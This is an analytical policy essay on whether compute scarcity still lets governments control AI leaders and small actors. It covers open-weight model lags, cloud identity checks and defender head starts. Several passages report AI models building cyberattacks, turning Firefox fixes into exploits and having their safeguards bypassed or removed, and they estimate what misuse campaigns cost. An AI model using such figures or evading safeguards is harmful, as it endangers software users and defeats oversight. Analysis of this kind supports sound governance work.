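But efficiency weakens a chokepoint fastest for tasks like surveillance, because a population produces a limited number of messages. If reading all of them takes 100,000 chips today, it will take 10,000 after a tenfold efficiency gain and 1,000 after another. A government could use the savings to analyse each message more closely, but at some point it would have the information it wants. The shortage would last longer for work such as scientific research, where there is always more to do.

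The chips needed for deployment are also less advanced than those needed to train a frontier model. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, reports in the Chinese state-run *Global Times* that analysts think China can offer affordable AI on domestic chips even while it has difficulty with frontier training. The newspaper has an obvious reason to play down the controls, but the claim is plausible. Outside China, chip controls do even less to limit the use of Chinese models. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services help those models spread.

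The argument is strongest when chokepoints are meant to give governments leverage over the leading AI developers. These companies spend what they save on larger models and more research, so they need more chips every year. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, including those that Google and other AI companies design. Governments keep this leverage as long as the best models need very large numbers of advanced chips, even if total compute use falls.

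A government can use that dependence to find out what developers are doing and to set conditions on further growth. One proposal would require cloud companies to verify who is using their chips and report it to the authorities. The newsletter *Weekly* notes that both the Biden and Trump administrations have proposed such rules. The American government could also regulate its own developers directly. Control over chips mainly helps it check that they comply, since a large data centre is much harder to hide than a training method.

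Clark reports that about 1,300 employees of AI companies have signed a statement asking the American government to help them pace AI progress. But the government is unlikely to slow American companies if it expects Chinese ones to overtake them. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic therefore argues that the United States can pace its own developers only if it also slows China. On this view, supervision at home depends on how well controls work abroad, which is less certain. With a sixfold lead, the United States could slow down somewhat even without stricter controls, but how much depends on how quickly Chinese developers can catch up by other means.

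## Where does the argument fail for governing small actors?

The Jevons argument fails for small actors because it concerns the world's total demand for compute, while the danger from one person or group depends on what a single capability costs. That cost falls as algorithms improve, whether or not total demand grows. It falls much further when a developer publishes a trained model, because people who download the model don't have to pay for its training.

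### The cost of one capability

Suppose a developer spends $100 million training the first model with some dangerous capability, and algorithmic efficiency then triples every year. If the price of compute stays the same, the cost of training another such model is

cost after t years = $100 million / 3^t

The table compares this cost with the world's total AI compute, which grows 2.5-fold a year in this example. Quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown at about that rate since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

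| Years later | Cost of training for the same capability | World's total AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1 |
| 2 | $11 million | 6 times as much |
| 4 | $1.2 million | 39 times as much |
| 6 | $137,000 | 244 times as much |
| 8 | $15,000 | 1,526 times as much |

After four years the capability costs about $1.2 million. Total demand does not appear in the formula, so the cost would be the same even if the world's compute use had halved. If chip prices also fell by a factor of 1.4 each year, the capability would cost about $320,000 by then.

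When two rival states both benefit from an efficiency gain, the ratio between their compute stays the same. But someone who only wants a capability that already exists needs a fixed level of performance, and each efficiency gain reduces the compute needed to reach that level.

A threefold annual fall in training costs is not an extreme assumption. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year, partly due to cheaper chips. The paper also cites a report that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million to train. At a threefold annual fall, matching GPT-4 would have cost about $13 million by January 2025. DeepSeek's R1, which scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, needed about $5.9 million of chip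 time, including its base model but excluding earlier research.

### Who gets the capability, and when

Heim, who defended export controls after DeepSeek's breakthrough, had already described why they would not contain a capability permanently. In his model with Pilz and Brown, an investment buys a number of operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance. When chips or algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less (the access effect) and a given investment buys more performance (the performance effect). *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) had introduced both effects to analyse what happens when AI needs less data.

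Pilz and colleagues illustrate the model with three kinds of actor. Large compute investors try to build the best models. Secondary actors, such as companies that add AI to their products, spend a lot but don't compete at the frontier. Compute-limited actors include individuals, academics and small collaborative projects. As efficiency improves, the large investor is the first to train a model with a new "Capability X", followed by the secondary actor and eventually the individual.

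The paper's diagram has no dates, but the delay formula for two rival countries gives some if we use budgets instead of chip stocks. If Capability X first costs $100 million and efficiency triples every year, a company with $1 million waits 4.2 years and an individual with $10,000 waits 8.4 years. After 8.4 years, the large investor can get 10,000 times as much effective compute for its original $100 million. It keeps its lead and its advantage in any contest that the better model wins, but the individual now has Capability X.

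The lead also shrinks when better performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of recognising handwritten digits, where classifiers passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s and left the leaders little to improve. If a moderately good model is enough to cause some harm, someone else's far better model protects people only if its owner can use it for defence.

### Skipping the training run

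The simple version of the model assumes that people can use only the AI models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues drop this assumption later in the paper, because some large developers publish their models' parameters. Instead of waiting 8.4 years, the individual can download an open-weight model as soon as someone publishes one that is good enough.

Open-weight models now take months to match closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A publicly available closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

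These lags keep growing until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. Earlier major releases were also about two to six months behind at launch, including R1 at 130 days. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lags for small actors may be longer.

Public benchmark scores can also make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public data but eight to ten months on private ones. Models are less likely to have trained on the private tests, so those results are probably a better guide to what someone could do with an open model.

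*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), published by Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model in October was six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. That model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet available. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests, including simulated attacks on computer networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In December, its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the lag had broadly held, with Kimi matching a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

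A lag in months doesn't measure how much less capable the open model is. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest ever jumps in capability, from two closed models. The open-weight GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched models from between November and February, so it was only months behind but lacked those gains. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

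Governments can still influence small actors through the developers that publish models, since training those models takes many chips. They could press developers to withhold weights when tests reveal a dangerous capability. But most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so Washington would achieve little by restricting American releases alone. On Raschka's figures, the overall lag would still be about three months if Amazon had never published Ergo, but up to six months if no Chinese company had published its weights. American policy doesn't yet attempt even domestic restrictions, because the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models leaves out open-source ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

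Restrictions also come too late for any model already published, because the developer cannot withdraw it. AISI points out that people can copy the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model on private machines that no one monitors.

### Running a model at home

The best open-weight models are too large for a home computer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model needs 2,800 gigabytes of memory, while Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32. Compressing each parameter to two bits would reduce the total to 700 gigabytes, still more than five times the maximum memory of a MacBook Pro.

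A small group could rent a server instead. Sixteen of Nvidia's B300 chips have enough memory to hold Kimi at one byte per parameter, and at the late-November rent they would cost about $174 an hour, or $4,200 a day. Someone willing to send requests to Moonshot can pay only for what they use, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

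Smaller models do run on home computers, but they lag further behind the best models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 32-billion-parameter model that LG released that July scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 75 percent for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Epoch AI cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be longer.

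The AI models that laptops can run have improved even without better laptops. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the best MacBook Pro had 128 gigabytes of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026, but the score of the best open-weight model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on another Artificial Analysis index. The article describes this as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a score of 20 on the index does not mean twice as much intelligence as a score of 10. The improvement is still large, and chip controls would have done nothing to prevent it once people owned the laptops.

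### High rents and small budgets

If cheaper AI makes chips scarce, the high cost of renting them might price small actors out. This is the most direct way a Jevons effect could help contain them.

Suppose chip rents triple in a year and then stay at that level. The table shows how the cost of a task that starts at $1,000 changes, using the earlier estimates of how fast costs fall at fixed capability. Those estimates include a 1.4-fold annual gain from cheaper chips, which the table removes because rents are rising instead.

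| Annual fall in cost, apart from cheaper chips | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold (better algorithms alone, science questions) | $940 | $290 |
| 3.8-fold (whole market, science questions) | $790 | $210 |
| 9.3-fold (Epoch AI's average over five benchmarks) | $320 | $35 |

Even the slowest of these declines cancels a tripling of rents within a year. Rents would therefore have to triple every year to keep small actors out, and that would also make AI unaffordable for most legitimate users. The 48 percent rise in B200 rents this autumn offset only about four months of algorithmic progress. Even a tenfold rise, which Dwarkesh Patel thinks possible, would offset about two years.

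Costs fall more slowly for old capabilities, so for the easiest tasks they could take several years to offset a tripling in compute rent. But those tasks already cost very little. The capabilities that worry governments most are new ones, and their costs fall fastest.

The sums are also small. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 attacked six recent versions of the Firefox browser, using about $1,000 of compute for each. If compute rent had been three times as high, each attack would have cost about $3,000. A company that runs a model millions of times a day would notice that increase much more than a criminal who needs one success. Someone who owns a suitable gaming card pays no rent.

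### Checking who rents the chips

Pilz and colleagues propose that large cloud providers verify their customers' identities, watch for suspicious activity and prepare to shut down models that are causing harm. A few such providers own much of the world's AI compute, which makes the proposal practical for large customers. Providers have occasionally cut customers off, as Amazon did with the social network Parler after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

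Small users become much harder to notice because their share of total compute keeps shrinking. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A $1,000 job is about one ten-millionth of that. If total compute grows 2.5-fold a year and the job needs a third as many operations each year as the year before, its share falls about 3,200-fold in four years.

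Someone who uses a small share of compute can still be identified. Banks check the identity of customers with tiny deposits, and a cloud provider could do the same for anyone who rents a chip. The check would deter some people and help investigators trace an attack afterwards. But the provider would learn little about a customer's intentions from a name and a payment card.

Suppose a provider has a million small customers, ten of whom are malicious. An automated system flags 90 percent of the malicious customers and 1 percent of the others. It catches nine of the ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent customers, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged customers is a real threat. Investigating them all would be expensive, and cutting them all off would drive away legitimate business.

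Raising the threshold solves that problem by excluding small users. The November export rule's threshold of about 760 H100s would help find a large training run, but sixteen chips running a downloaded model are far below it.

How much a provider can see also depends on what it sells. A company that hosts a model receives every request and can refuse the dangerous ones, while a company that only rents out chips may know little beyond how many the customer used and for how long. Malicious customers would tend to rent chips or use their own, and could move to another provider or country if a provider asked too many questions. Identity checks are still worth having because they help identify who was responsible for misuse, but they cannot replace the control that the developer of a closed model has over how it is used.

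### A head start for defenders

The leaders' advantage could still protect everyone else if they use each new model for defence before small actors get something similar. Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 and called the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. The company gave access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

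In May, Amodei estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). GLM-5.3 came out in August, about four months after Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was good at building complete attacks without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's own models. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu AI, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of other open-weight models.

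Defenders can find many flaws in four months, but they may not have time to fix them everywhere. Mozilla, the developer of Firefox, publishes fixes before the updated browser reaches users. In the Firefox test, GLM-5.3 worked out from a published fix how to attack people who did not have it yet.

Suppose the delay is longer, and defenders get a new model five months before attackers do. They find a flaw in the first month, and the software's maker publishes a fix in the second. Home users install it by the third month and are safe. A hospital that updates its equipment once a year installs it in the twelfth, so attackers with the new model have seven months to use the flaw. A better AI model would find the flaw sooner but would not make the hospital update any faster. The Next Web quotes a similar objection from a critic of open releases, who says that a ransomware gang can change tactics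 in a week and a hospital cannot.

Open-weight models help defenders too. The same article reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Tucker and colleagues argue more generally that the effect on misuse depends on how quickly people adopt defences and whether attack or defence gains more from better AI. Finding software flaws can favour defenders, because a developer can search its own product before release and pay about the same as an attacker would.

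Large total compute is an advantage here. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders can run many more copies of their models than others can, even when those models are barely better. If one search costs $1,000, searching 100,000 programs costs $100 million, which the largest technology companies could easily afford. But someone has to agree to pay, and the people who maintain the programs have to deal with the results.

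The wave of critical vulnerabilities disclosed in October 2026 put that system under pressure. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, calls it the moment when AI's cyber risks "started to materialize". He notes reports that emergency responders were strained, but takes this as a sign that the system was working, since more people were trying to repair the internet. Disclosures also rise when defenders find and report more flaws, so the wave is ambiguous evidence of greater risk. It does show that repairs can fall behind discovery, and when they do, finding flaws even earlier helps less.

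In other areas the head start may be worth very little. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may strongly favour attackers, since a model that can design a harmful substance may appear long before any model can find a cure for it. Some specialised biology models also need little compute to train. Training AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the operations used for GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues therefore suggest controlling other things an attacker would need, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA.

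### A few runs or a large fleet

How far compute limits a small actor depends on how much work the model has to do for each victim. Prices from AISI's tests give a rough idea. One long attempt at a simulated network attack used up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost only $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although that model got less far. The table applies the GLM-5.2 price to three hypothetical kinds of misuse:

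| | Targets | Tokens per target | Total tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long attempt against one network | 1 | 100 million | 100 million | $46 |
| A short exchange of messages with each of a million people | 1 million | 10,000 | 10 billion | $4,600 |
| Ten long attempts against each of 10,000 organisations | 10,000 | 1 billion | 10 trillion | $4.6 million |

The costs are approximate. Short exchanges repeat less text than a long agent session, so they would probably cost several times more than the table shows, and an attempt may fail. Still, almost anyone could afford the first kind of misuse and a small criminal group could afford the second, but most small actors could not afford the third.

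Scarce chips do almost nothing to prevent misuse that needs little compute, and such misuse can still harm many people. Once someone has a working attack on a widely used program, they can copy it and use it against millions of people without running the model again. Someone who wants expert advice on a single dangerous project may also need only a few answers, and the remaining obstacles are materials and practical skill.

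Compute still limits misuse that needs new and lengthy work for every target, or many agents working at the same time. A group running 100,000 agents at once would need 2,000 H200s if each chip could serve 50 agents. Renting those chips at November's market rate would cost about $313,000 a day. A cloud provider would notice an order of that size, and high rents would make it harder for the group to afford. Pilz and colleagues argue that overseeing large compute users would let governments intervene quickly when such a deployment caused harm.

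This limit weakens as well. If efficiency triples every year, the $4.6 million campaign in the table will cost about $57,000 after four years. Fleets of agents are also becoming easier to hide. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could serve about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. At that rate, the fleet of 100,000 would need the equivalent of about 640 H200s after two years. A threshold of 760 H100s would cover the fleet today but would no longer cover it by then.
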